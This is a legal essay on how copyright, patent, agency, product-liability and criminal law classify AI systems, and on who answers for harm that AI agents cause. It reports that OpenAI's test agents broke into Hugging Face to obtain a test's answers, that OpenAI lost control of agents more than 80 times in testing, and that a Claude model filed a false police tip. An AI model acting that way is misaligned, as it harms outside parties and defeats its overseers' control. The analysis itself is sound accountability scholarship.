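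Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think automated companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Critics were not persuaded, and in August the government retreated when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced an amendment to require a responsible person behind every automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) says this rules out a company with no human participation, but it also reports that the responsible party could be a human or a legal person. If that party can be a second company, an owner could appoint one with no more money than the first. A rival bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would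 close that gap by requiring each company to have at least one identifiable human responsible for it.

The government's bill was still in a Senate committee in late August. A month later, on a visit to the United Nations in New York, Milei promised AI companies "limited liability", according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026). Experts quoted in the title fear that the bill would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

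## Whether these treatments contradict one another

Even under Argentina's bill, an AI system would remain a legal object, but judges and officials describe it differently at almost every step of the running example of the laboratory's research agent.

| Step | Field of law | Label for the system | Question to decide | Who gains from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copies books to train the model | Copyright | Learner, in the developer's argument | Was the company's copying fair? | The developer |
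| The agent drafts a report | Copyright | Tool | Did a person decide how the report expresses its ideas? | Anyone who wants to copy the report |
| The agent proposes an enzyme | Patent law | Laboratory equipment | Did a person conceive the invention? | The laboratory, if its staff had the idea; otherwise its rivals |
| The agent orders chemicals | Contract and agency law | Electronic agent, a kind of tool | Whose order is it? | The supplier |
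| The agent breaks into a server | Product liability | Product | Was the design defective? | The server's owner |
| The same break-in | Agency law | Tool, not employee | Was the laboratory careless? | The laboratory |
| The server's owner looks for someone to sue | Legal personhood | Object | Can the agent owe anything itself? | Victims, when an owner would like to hide behind the software |

No label for the agent favors the same party in every case. The laboratory would want the agent treated as equipment in the patent application and as a tool after the break-in. But when it is billed for the 500 kilograms of salt the agent ordered, it would rather have the agent treated as an employee who exceeded his authority.

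### The argument for a contradiction

The charge that the law contradicts itself rests on three premises:

1. Copyright law treats an AI system as a learner, as it would a person.
2. Other fields of law treat the same system as a thing.
3. Nothing can be both a learner and a thing.

If all of these claims are true, some field of law is wrong about what an AI system is, so anyone who thinks the law is consistent has to reject at least one of the claims.

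### Whether copyright treats the system as a learner

None of the US rulings on AI training gives a model a legal status. Judge Alsup came closest in *Bartz*, where he compared training to reading and to teaching schoolchildren. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, reconstructs his reasoning as a deduction: copyright does not restrict learning, training is learning, so copyright does not restrict training. Smit thinks "training is learning" is a metaphor that Alsup took literally. He adds that a judge who accepts it may come to see charging a company for training as absurd, because it resembles charging children for learning to read.

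This reading would make the first premise true of at least one judge, but Smit concedes in a footnote that Alsup may only have thought the two kinds of learning similar enough for the law to treat them alike. Alexander and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the ruling depends on the metaphor. US judges call a use of a work transformative in two senses. A parody is transformative because it turns a song into a new one with a new meaning. A legal database can be transformative without changing a word of the lawyers' briefs it copies, because the lawyers wrote them to help clients and the database's customers search them for research. Only the first sense raises the question of who supplied the new meaning, which might make a model look like an author. Under the second, a judge needs to look only at what the company did with its copies. Alsup cited the case about the briefs, and he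 was ruling on the training of Claude, not on anything Claude had written.

Judge Chhabria's decision in *Kadrey* is better evidence against the premise. He rejected the comparison with human learning and still found Meta's training highly transformative. Two judges who disagreed about the comparison thus took the same view of the purpose of training, and both were judging what a company had done with books. Smit notes that a group of copyright professors had made the same comparison in support of the authors.

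The first premise is therefore false as stated, but some judges and many lawyers do use human learning as an analogy when they assess a company's copying.

### How one thing can have several labels

The premise that other fields treat AI systems as things is correct, but that treatment does not imply that they cannot learn. The European Union's product liability directive lists a product's ability to keep learning among the facts that a court must consider. A product can learn in that sense without being anything like a person, so the third premise is doubtful.

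The law also describes trained animals in more than one way, and courts can decide cases without settling on a single description. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug-detection dog's record in training can give police good reason to trust its alert and search a vehicle, so how well the dog had learned mattered a great deal. A police dog is also property that its department can buy and sell, and an animal that can suffer and that the public may not torture.

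One field of law can classify the same person in more than one way, as negligence law does with children. American courts usually decide whether a child was careless by comparing the child with others of the same age. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), however, Washington's Supreme Court held a thirteen-year-old driving a snowmobile to the standard of an adult, because a powerful machine is just as dangerous to other people when a child drives it.

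A company can legally count as a person without getting every protection described as "personal". In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T tried to stop the government from releasing documents about it. The Freedom of Information Act protects "personal privacy", and a related statute defines "person" to include corporations. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no "personal privacy" under the Act, because people do not use "personal" to refer to companies.

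Many legal theorists explain such cases by saying that a legal term takes its meaning from the purpose of the rule it appears in. Lon Fuller gave the best-known example in a 1958 debate with H. L. A. Hart about a rule against taking vehicles into a park. Fuller imagined local people wanting to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck fits the dictionary definition of a vehicle, but deciding whether the rule forbids the memorial also requires knowing whether the rule is meant to prevent noise, accidents or ugliness.

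In 1935 Felix Cohen made a similar complaint about companies. New York's highest court had asked whether a Pennsylvania coal company was "in" New York, as though a company were a physical object with a location. Cohen thought the judges should have asked whether it was fair to make the company defend a lawsuit there. By his reasoning, asking whether an AI system is a learner is just as unhelpful until someone says what depends on the answer.

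A case about disability benefits shows how two claims that seem contradictory can both be true. A woman named Cleveland lost her job after a stroke, told the US government that she was unable to work, and received benefits. She then sued her former employer, saying that she could have done the job with reasonable adjustments. Davis (2003), in *Judicial Estoppel and Inconsistent Positions of Law Applied to Fact*, discusses the Supreme Court's 1999 decision that such claims can "comfortably exist side by side". The benefits rules took no account of adjustments that an employer might make, while the disability discrimination law did. The Court still expected her to explain the apparent conflict, and it is sensible to expect the same of AI companies.

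So the third premise also fails, and so does the argument. But although two labels can be compatible, some of the claims people make under them may still conflict.

### Conflicts in wording

Some conflicts disappear when one replaces a word with a plain description. Colorado's 2024 AI act defined a high-risk system as one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". Alexander and colleagues see a risk of incoherence here, because the law treats the system as an object but describes it as making decisions. A drafter could have written that a landlord relies on the system's output when choosing tenants, without changing the landlord's duties. The term "electronic agent" in the law on automated contracts is likewise awkward at worst, because a plain description could replace it without changing anyone's duties.

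The word "memorise" is more dangerous, because lawyers have drawn conclusions from it. After the London court ruled for Stability AI, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz wrote that copyright gives authors no control over memorisation, since otherwise "memorizing a poem could land you in court". Smit, who quotes him, objects that the argument depends on treating the model's memory like a person's. The comparison is unconvincing if one instead describes a company keeping a file from which anyone can recover the poem.

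Alexander and colleagues also criticise a 2025 Texas law that forbids developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. The law does not cover a chatbot that encourages suicide when nobody intended it to. This is a serious gap in the law, but not a contradiction.

### Conflicts about facts

Other conflicts would remain even if everyone used the same words, because the parties disagree about what a system does or who controls it. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to Alexander and colleagues, OpenAI argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. A Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the free-speech group FIRE argued that a chatbot's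 words reflect its developers' expressive choices. The more developers decide what a chatbot says, the easier it is to accept FIRE's argument over OpenAI's.

Both can be partly right, because a developer can control how often its model produces a certain kind of sentence without controlling each sentence. OpenAI could not have predicted the sentence about Walters, but it could test how often ChatGPT invents accusations and train it to invent fewer. A judge considering free speech may care most about the individual sentence, while one considering product safety will care more about the rate.

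Courts can still contradict each other about facts, even when their rules serve different purposes. If one court found that a company's filter stopped nearly all dangerous replies, and another found that the same filter stopped hardly any in the same period, at least one of them would be wrong.

Google told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model. Smit cites research that recovered the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from one of Meta's Llama models, and estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data. Google's claim is therefore too broad, at least if "copy" means something the text can be recovered from.

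A company could reply that numbers nobody can read are not a copy. Makers of player pianos won with that argument in *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), where the US Supreme Court held that a perforated paper roll was not a copy of a song because people could not read the music from it. Smit recounts how, in the same year, the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gave composers control over these same devices. Two courts could similarly agree on all the facts about what is inside a language model and still disagree about whether it legally holds a copy.

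Disputes over authorship mix the two in the same way. Smit supports the US Copyright Office's view that prompts alone give a user too little control by noting that most image generators of this type can start from any of 4,294,967,296 patterns of random noise. Each pattern gives a different picture for the same prompt. If the prompt made its writer the author of all of them, the writer would in effect own an idea. The judges in Beijing could accept that number and still call Li an author, because Li claimed only one picture and had adjusted the settings to get it.

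### Benefits without burdens

Comparing AI systems to people can also create a conflict of values if companies get the advantages of the comparison without the duties that people have. President Trump made a typical argument for these advantages in a July 2025 speech that Smit quotes. He said that someone who reads an article may learn from it, and that AI should be able to use "that pool of knowledge" without thousands of contract negotiations.

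Suppose a company hires a thousand people to read lawfully bought books and write reports for its customers. It owes the authors nothing for what its staff learn, but it will probably have to pay if one of them breaks into a stranger's server to finish a report. If the company replaces the staff with an AI system and other courts follow Alsup, it still owes the authors nothing for the training, but it is no longer automatically liable for the break-in as an employer would be.

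Each half of that result makes sense by itself. Alsup was applying the fair use factors, and agency law's rule that software cannot commit a wrong has a rationale. Together they make software cheaper than staff for a reason unrelated to how well either does the work. A legislature might want to encourage AI in this way, but none has decided to. This seems to be the most serious inconsistency between the fields, and recognizing it doesn't require any assumption about what an AI system really is.

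Atkinson, in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, says that society can exempt both people and AI from copyright when they learn, exempt only people, or exempt neither. He would exempt neither. His list leaves out an exemption for AI alone, which he accuses the companies of seeking. It also leaves out Alsup's position, which lets a company train on books it has bought. That position treats people and AI almost equally within copyright, and the unequal treatment appears only when the law on harm is included.

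Opponents of AI companies can be selective too. The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison between training and human learning, but it likened a user's prompt to a client's instructions to a painter. Qian Wang, a Chinese copyright scholar whom Smit discusses, says that a user has no better claim to a generated picture than an art teacher has to the paintings of thirty students. These comparisons put the machine in the place of a human artist, though only to show how little the user contributed. That use is defensible, but anyone who accepts it cannot object to the companies' comparison merely because a machine is not a person, and has to explain why learning is different from painting.

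### One party arguing both ways

The last kind of conflict arises when one party changes how it describes an AI system to suit its argument. OpenAI did this in one Munich case, where it said that its model had only learned from the song lyrics and that users were responsible for producing them. IAPP's *Why friction around AI copyright liability is likely to continue* quotes the commentator Procas, who accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of planning to "shift legal responsibility to the users". She thinks the public will dislike this, since people can infringe copyright with AI tools without meaning to.

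Stephen Thaler changed his position more plainly. He first said that his machine had made a picture on its own. He later said that he was the author himself, but he raised this argument too late for the judges to consider it.

Arguing both ways is not improper in itself. US federal procedure lets a party plead inconsistent claims and defences in the alternative, because at the start of a case nobody knows which facts the evidence will support. For example, a defendant may plead both that it never borrowed a kettle and that the kettle was already broken when borrowed. But if a party wins by arguing one position and then returns to court to argue the opposite, American judges can stop it under a doctrine called judicial estoppel.

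#### New Hampshire v. Maine

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001) is the leading decision on the doctrine. The two states share a river, and a royal decree of 1740 put their border at the "Middle of the River". In the 1970s, during a dispute over lobster fishing, they agreed that this meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and the Court entered a judgment on that basis. In 2000 New Hampshire sued again, now claiming that the border ran along Maine's shore, which would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard. The Court dismissed the claim.

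Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion lists three considerations. The party's new position must be clearly inconsistent with its old one. Judges also ask whether the party persuaded a court to accept the old position, because otherwise there is little risk of conflicting court decisions. Finally, they ask whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage or unfairly harm its opponent. These considerations guide each judge's discretion and are not a fixed test. Davis explains that because the doctrine exists to protect the courts, many courts let an opponent invoke it even if that opponent took no part in the first case.

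#### Whether estoppel would stop an AI company

Estoppel would probably not stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT a learner in New York and a tool in Florida. The two descriptions are not clearly inconsistent, just as Cleveland's two statements about her ability to work were not. OpenAI also had not won by calling ChatGPT a learner, in Munich or, by the end of October 2026, in New York. And it was a spokesman who used the phrase "general-purpose tool", when speaking to journalists, while estoppel covers only positions a party takes in legal proceedings.

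Anthropic won a ruling that its training was fair use, but the authors who sued it made the comparison with teaching a person. If Anthropic now called Claude a tool in an injury case, it would not contradict a claim that its win had depended on.

The force of estoppel also depends on the type of statement. It works best against a party that changes its account of a plain fact, such as whether a traffic light was red. Davis found in 2003 that appeals courts disagreed about whether it also covers legal conclusions. One court applied it to someone who had changed position on whether a will placed a house in trust. Another refused to apply it to someone who had called a local charge a tax and later denied it was one. Davis would apply estoppel when a party changes how it applies the law to particular facts, but not when it changes its view of the law itself. Under that approach, estoppel would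 probably cover a change of position on whether a particular chatbot is a product, but not on whether software in general can ever be one.

A company would take a greater legal risk if it changed its account of its own engineering. Suppose a developer wins a copyright case by proving that its filter reliably blocks passages from novels, then tells a jury in a later case that no filter can reliably block any kind of content. A judge might well hold it to the first account. The developer could still try to explain the difference, since software can compare an answer with a stored novel far more easily than it can recognize that a conversation is putting someone at risk.

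Injured people have a simpler option, because US rules of evidence generally let one side use the other side's earlier statements against it, whether or not a court accepted them. A lawyer for a bereaved family could ask a company's engineer why the company had called its filters effective in a copyright case. The company could still argue that the two situations differ, and the jury would decide whether to believe it.

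### How much coherence the law needs

These conflicts matter only if there is some reason for different fields of law to be consistent. The best-known reason comes from the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argues in *Law's Empire* (1986) that a government should treat everyone according to a single coherent set of principles, an ideal he calls integrity. Suppose voters are evenly divided about racial discrimination, and Parliament compromises by forbidding it on buses and allowing it in restaurants. Each side gets half of what it wants. Dworkin thinks most people would still object, because no principle justifies treating buses and restaurants differently.

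Integrity does not require every field of law to use the same label. Dworkin allows judges to begin with the field closest to their case, but he wants them to question that field's boundary if no principle supports it. Canada once had such a boundary. Women gained the vote in federal elections in 1918, but the government did not accept that they were "persons" who could sit in the Senate. Alexander and colleagues use this as an example of an unstable legal status. The Privy Council ended it in 1929, in the *Persons* case. Voting and sitting in the Senate were different matters with different rules, but that difference gave no reason to exclude women from the Senate.

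The same test, whether a principle explains the difference, separates harmless differences in AI law from troubling ones. A principle explains why a patent office looks for a human idea while a product liability court looks for a safer design. It is much harder to find one that explains why a company should be automatically liable for harm caused by its human researchers but not for harm caused by the software that replaces them.

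The legal philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that a whole legal system should have this kind of unity. Alexander and colleagues list him among the theorists who consider coherence essential, and he did think that people must be able to understand and follow the law. But in "The Relevance of Coherence" (1992), which they cite, Raz mostly argues against expecting one set of principles to run through the whole of the law. Parliaments and courts with different aims have made the law over centuries, often by compromise, and morality may contain several values that can't be reduced to one. A judge who imposed a single theory on the result would have to override settlements that others had the authority to make. Raz saw more value in coherence within a single area of law, where the rules serve connected aims.

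Raz's view fits the labels for AI better. The developer of the research agent needs to be able to obey both patent law and product liability law, whether or not they share a theory of machines. In May 2025, a judge in the New York copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. This practical conflict between two duties would have existed even if everyone had agreed about whether ChatGPT learns.

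### Whether object status will keep working

Alexander and colleagues judge what AI systems should be in law mainly by coherence, asking which classification would leave the law with the fewest contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They do not argue that AI systems can suffer or deserve anything. They conclude that treating the systems of 2025 as objects causes some strain, but treating them as persons would cause more.

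They find existing strain in the law on harm, copyright and safety regulation. Judges can accept odd descriptions, such as that a chatbot produces fluent sentences but never speaks. The difficult question in an injury case is how to protect victims without stopping useful products, and making the chatbot a legal person would not answer it. Lawmakers can instead use strict liability, compulsory insurance or rules that make harm easier to prove. In a directive on AI liability that it withdrew in 2025, the European Commission proposed making harm easier to prove while still treating AI systems as objects.

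It seems strange that a model's output could transform an author's work by adding new meaning but not be creative enough for copyright. Alexander and colleagues think courts can avoid a contradiction by deciding whose point of view determines whether a work has new meaning. If courts accept meaning that readers find, even if no author intended it, the output might be a fair use and still belong to nobody. If courts instead require a legal person who meant something by the work, output with no human author would qualify for neither fair use nor copyright. Either rule is consistent as long as judges do not switch between them.

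Personhood would add problems that object status avoids. A court has to know who the defendant is, and whether it is the same defendant that signed a contract last year. But a company can run thousands of copies of one model, retrain it, and merge it with another. It is unclear which copy would be the person, whether retraining would create a new person, and who would owe the debts of two merged systems. A legislature could avoid these problems by attaching a company to the system, but AI developers are already companies and can set up subsidiaries themselves. Alexander and colleagues see few problems in today's cases that another company would solve.

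They expect the balance to change when people want to give AI systems rights rather than only recover money for the harm they do. Someone may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance, or have it look after the children. An object cannot consent to a marriage. If a legislature made an exception for weddings, it would have to decide whether the robot could adopt, divorce, pay tax or sign school forms. Each exception would require another, until the robot had most of the rights and duties of a legal person without being recognised as one. They argue that the obstacle in such cases is the robot's classification as an object, which even clever liability rules will not remove.

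Jurisdictions may also disagree about whether an AI can be a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, though the legal effect is unclear, while Utah has ruled out legal personhood for AI. If one jurisdiction allowed a person to marry an AI, another might treat the AI as property.

These predictions are less convincing than the account of current law. The law already lets people leave money for the benefit of an object. American states allow pet trusts, in which a trustee holds money and spends it on an animal's care, and a legislature could extend them to robots with a one-sentence amendment. Marriage is harder, but a state could coherently refuse to recognize any marriage to a robot. Many people might come to think that rule cruel. If so, they would be objecting to its effect on the robot or on the person who loved it. They would need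 an argument about what such robots are like, and Alexander and colleagues set out to make their case without one.

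## Who answers for harm an AI agent causes on its own

A company is automatically liable if an employee breaks into a server as part of the job, but not if its software does. When software is responsible for the break-in, the server's owner has to find somebody who was at fault, and there may be nobody. Philosophers described this problem about two decades before laboratories could have AI agents do their research.

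### The responsibility gap

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no one is responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause. He started from the widely shared view that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing roughly how it will behave and being able to change that behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets that condition. But a machine that learns while it works keeps changing the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do next. Matthias concluded that neither has enough control to be responsible. Today's agents mostly stop learning before release, but nobody can predict each of their steps, which is enough for his argument to apply.

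One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle that explores Mars. If an operator on Earth steers it into a hole, the operator may be to blame. If the vehicle falls in after choosing its own route, based on ground it has already crossed, the operator was not steering and no programmer wrote the rule that sent it there. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas could not close.

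Critics reply that some person always chose to build the machine or put it to work. Deborah Johnson argued in "Technology with No Human Responsibility?" (2015) that a gap in responsibility will appear only if people design machines and assign duties for them in ways that allow it. A developer who cannot predict what a system will do knows this and still decides to release it. Ayres and Balkin likewise want the law to regulate the people who use AI, "including their choices to use AI in the first place".

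This reply works for compensation. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage, however careful it was, even though it could not predict where each stone would land. The reply works less well for blame, because deciding to run a small risk of a break-in is different from deciding to break in. A legislature can still make the developer pay for the break-in, but a court that convicted the developer's engineers of hacking would be punishing them for something they did not do.

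Alexander and colleagues use "responsibility gap" for any mismatch between how the law attributes responsibility and how people think it should. The definition also covers the opposite mistake, in which someone with little control gets the blame.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system causes harm, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

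One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots misread what was happening and stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed pilot error, but Elish argues that automation had left the pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

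A death in Arizona shows how the law can produce the same result. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had failed at the one task she was there to do. But she had no say in the software, and nobody who did was criminally charged. The jury in the Tesla case reached a better result by dividing the loss between driver and manufacturer.

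The laboratory in the running example could create a crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose it has a junior scientist approve everything its research agent does, and the agent sends her 300 requests an hour. If one of those requests is for the break-in, she will be on record as having approved it, even though she had only about 12 seconds to review each request.

Members of the public can also be held responsible for an AI system's mistakes. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Three Harvard researchers whose views Farrar reports would make the city compensate anyone harmed. But an owner who followed the advice would probably still have broken the law, because a mistake about what the law allows is rarely an excuse.

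### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a break-in like the one in the running example happened at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it did not yet know whose AI agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone told them to attack another company.

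Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot reported that he was not suing OpenAI and wanted it to provide $100 million worth of computing power instead.

After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). LASST may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, because the law lets the owner or lessee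 of the affected computers or data claim compensation.

The state does not have that problem. It opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued on 16 November. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that part of the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every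 major AI developer has identified.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It describes "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" as "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the earlier injury cases, OpenAI directed attention to the user by calling ChatGPT a tool. Here the only user was OpenAI, so the tool framing helps the state. OpenAI's account, in which the models "inferred" where the answers might be and "searched" for a way in, makes them sound much more like independent actors.

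The two sides' documents also differ on how and when OpenAI learned of the problem. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. According to the complaint, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if staff noticed the activity without realizing how far it had gone. The difference could matter in court because a company that notices warning signs and carries on is easier to call careless than one that notices none, unless the second company wasn't looking for them.

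Farrar presents the incident as a version of the hardest case, a dangerous AI system for which no one is accountable. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. But the legal ground for making OpenAI pay is still uncertain, and so is whether Hugging Face would receive any of the money. The remedies California lists are mostly meant to change and punish OpenAI's conduct.

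### A false tip in Philadelphia

Another incident that July did almost no damage. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

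A lawsuit over the tip would achieve little. The police lost some time but suffered no injury or property damage, and US courts generally do not let public bodies recover the cost of their ordinary services from whoever made them necessary.

Suppose instead that the tip had named an innocent man, and detectives had searched his home. In many states, he could win a defamation claim over a statement to the police only if the speaker acted with malice. If an employee had invented the story to please an employer, the man could prove malice by showing that the employee knew it was false. If a model had invented it, he would have to show that someone at Anthropic knew it was false, and apparently nobody there noticed the tip when the model sent it.

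### One intrusion under four rules

The choice of liability rule matters most when the person running an agent has been fairly careful. Suppose a company builds and runs an agent that breaks into a stranger's server and does $2 million of damage. A more secure environment would have cost $100,000 and prevented the intrusion.

Under negligence law, courts ask whether leaving out that precaution was unreasonable. American judges sometimes decide this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. They multiply the loss by its probability to get the expected loss. If the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, leaving it out is negligent.

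If the risk of an intrusion is 3%, the expected loss is 0.03 × $2 million, or $60,000. Spending $100,000 to avoid it would be wasteful, so the company is not negligent and the stranger bears the whole $2 million. If the risk is above 5%, the expected loss exceeds the cost of the precaution, and the company is negligent for not taking it. At 6%, for example, the expected loss is $120,000, and the company owes the stranger $2 million.

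| Rule | Risk of 3% | Risk of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Stranger bears $2 million | Company pays $2 million |
| Strict liability | Company pays $2 million | Company pays $2 million |
| Vicarious liability, as for an employee | Company pays $2 million | Company pays $2 million |
| Agent is a legal person with $50,000 | Agent pays $50,000; stranger bears $1.95 million | Agent pays $50,000; stranger bears $1.95 million |

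These results depend on several assumptions. The company left out the precaution, which would have removed the whole risk. Everyone knows the size of the risk, the company can pay, and the stranger can prove what happened at no cost. For vicarious liability, the court treats the break-in as a wrong within the scope of the agent's work. In the last row, the agent is liable without proof of carelessness and its owner is not liable at all. If the owner were still liable for its own negligence, it would owe the remaining $1.95 million at a risk of 6%, but nothing at 3%.

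Strict liability would not make the company take more care in this example. At 3% it would still skip the precaution, because its expected liability of $60,000 is less than the precaution's $100,000 cost. At 6% it would buy the precaution under either strict liability or negligence. The main difference is that under strict liability the company, rather than the victim, bears the loss from intrusions that are not worth preventing. The company must then count that loss when it decides whether to run the agent at all, as in Lior's example of the delivery robot.

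Making the agent a legal person gives its owner the weakest incentive to spend on safety. The owner can lose at most the $50,000 it gave the agent, so it would not spend $100,000 on safety even if an intrusion were certain.

The negligence result depends on the assumptions. If the precaution only reduced the risk from 6% to 3%, it would save an expected $60,000, and leaving it out would not be negligent. Whether a court considers one run of the agent or many can matter even more. If each run carries a risk of only 0.1%, the expected loss from one run is $2,000, and a $100,000 precaution seems excessive. But if the same secure environment would protect 100 runs, it prevents an expected loss of $200,000, and leaving it out is negligent. A developer that tests agents all day should be judged on all its tests, since it pays for the environment only once.

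In practice, nobody knows the risk this precisely. The 80 losses of control help California show that OpenAI could have foreseen another one, but calculating the risk also requires knowing how many tests the company ran and how many of those incidents could have hurt an outsider.

### The problem of intent

Many laws, unlike negligence, depend on what someone meant to do. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorization. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, explains that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made the same point about OpenAI in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that a hacker has to break in "knowingly". Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking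 Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no criminal charges had followed by 13 October.

The law does not treat software as something that can commit a crime, so a court would not find a guilty mind in the agents. OpenAI's staff could have one, but they wanted the agents to hack only the practice targets in the test. Criminal law can transfer an intention from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. That rule does not apply here because attacking your own practice targets is legal, so the staff had no guilty intention to transfer.

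LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's access. The word "causes" makes it easier to connect OpenAI to what its agents did, but LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. Even if true, that would not by itself show that OpenAI knew the agents were inside another company's computers. If staff saw them there and let them continue, knowledge would be easy to prove from that moment on.

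California's lawyers allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble before the attack. Which of the two it did would be crucial in a hacking case, because ignoring a sign suggests knowledge, while missing one suggests carelessness. It matters less under unfair competition and nuisance law, where the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to break into anything.

If an OpenAI engineer had hacked Hugging Face to improve the company's test results, OpenAI could have been criminally liable even without any criminal intent of its own. Under a rule the Supreme Court approved in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for its benefit, and the employee's intention counts as the company's. Fortune (2026) wrote that the law is unclear on whether the AI agents are entities in their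 own right or an extension of the company. Treating them as an extension would not be enough for a conviction, because it would make the break-in OpenAI's act but would not show that anyone had criminal intent.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin think the law should stop looking for intentions that AI systems do not have. They point out that the law can already ascribe an intention or compare conduct with an outside standard. Tort law does the first when it treats people who know that harm is substantially certain as if they intended it. Negligence law does the second by comparing a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

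Courts could apply two methods to AI. First, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Second, where the law requires proof that a human being acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. In copyright cases, for example, damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful. Because a model has no will, a judge would look at how carefully people designed and used it.

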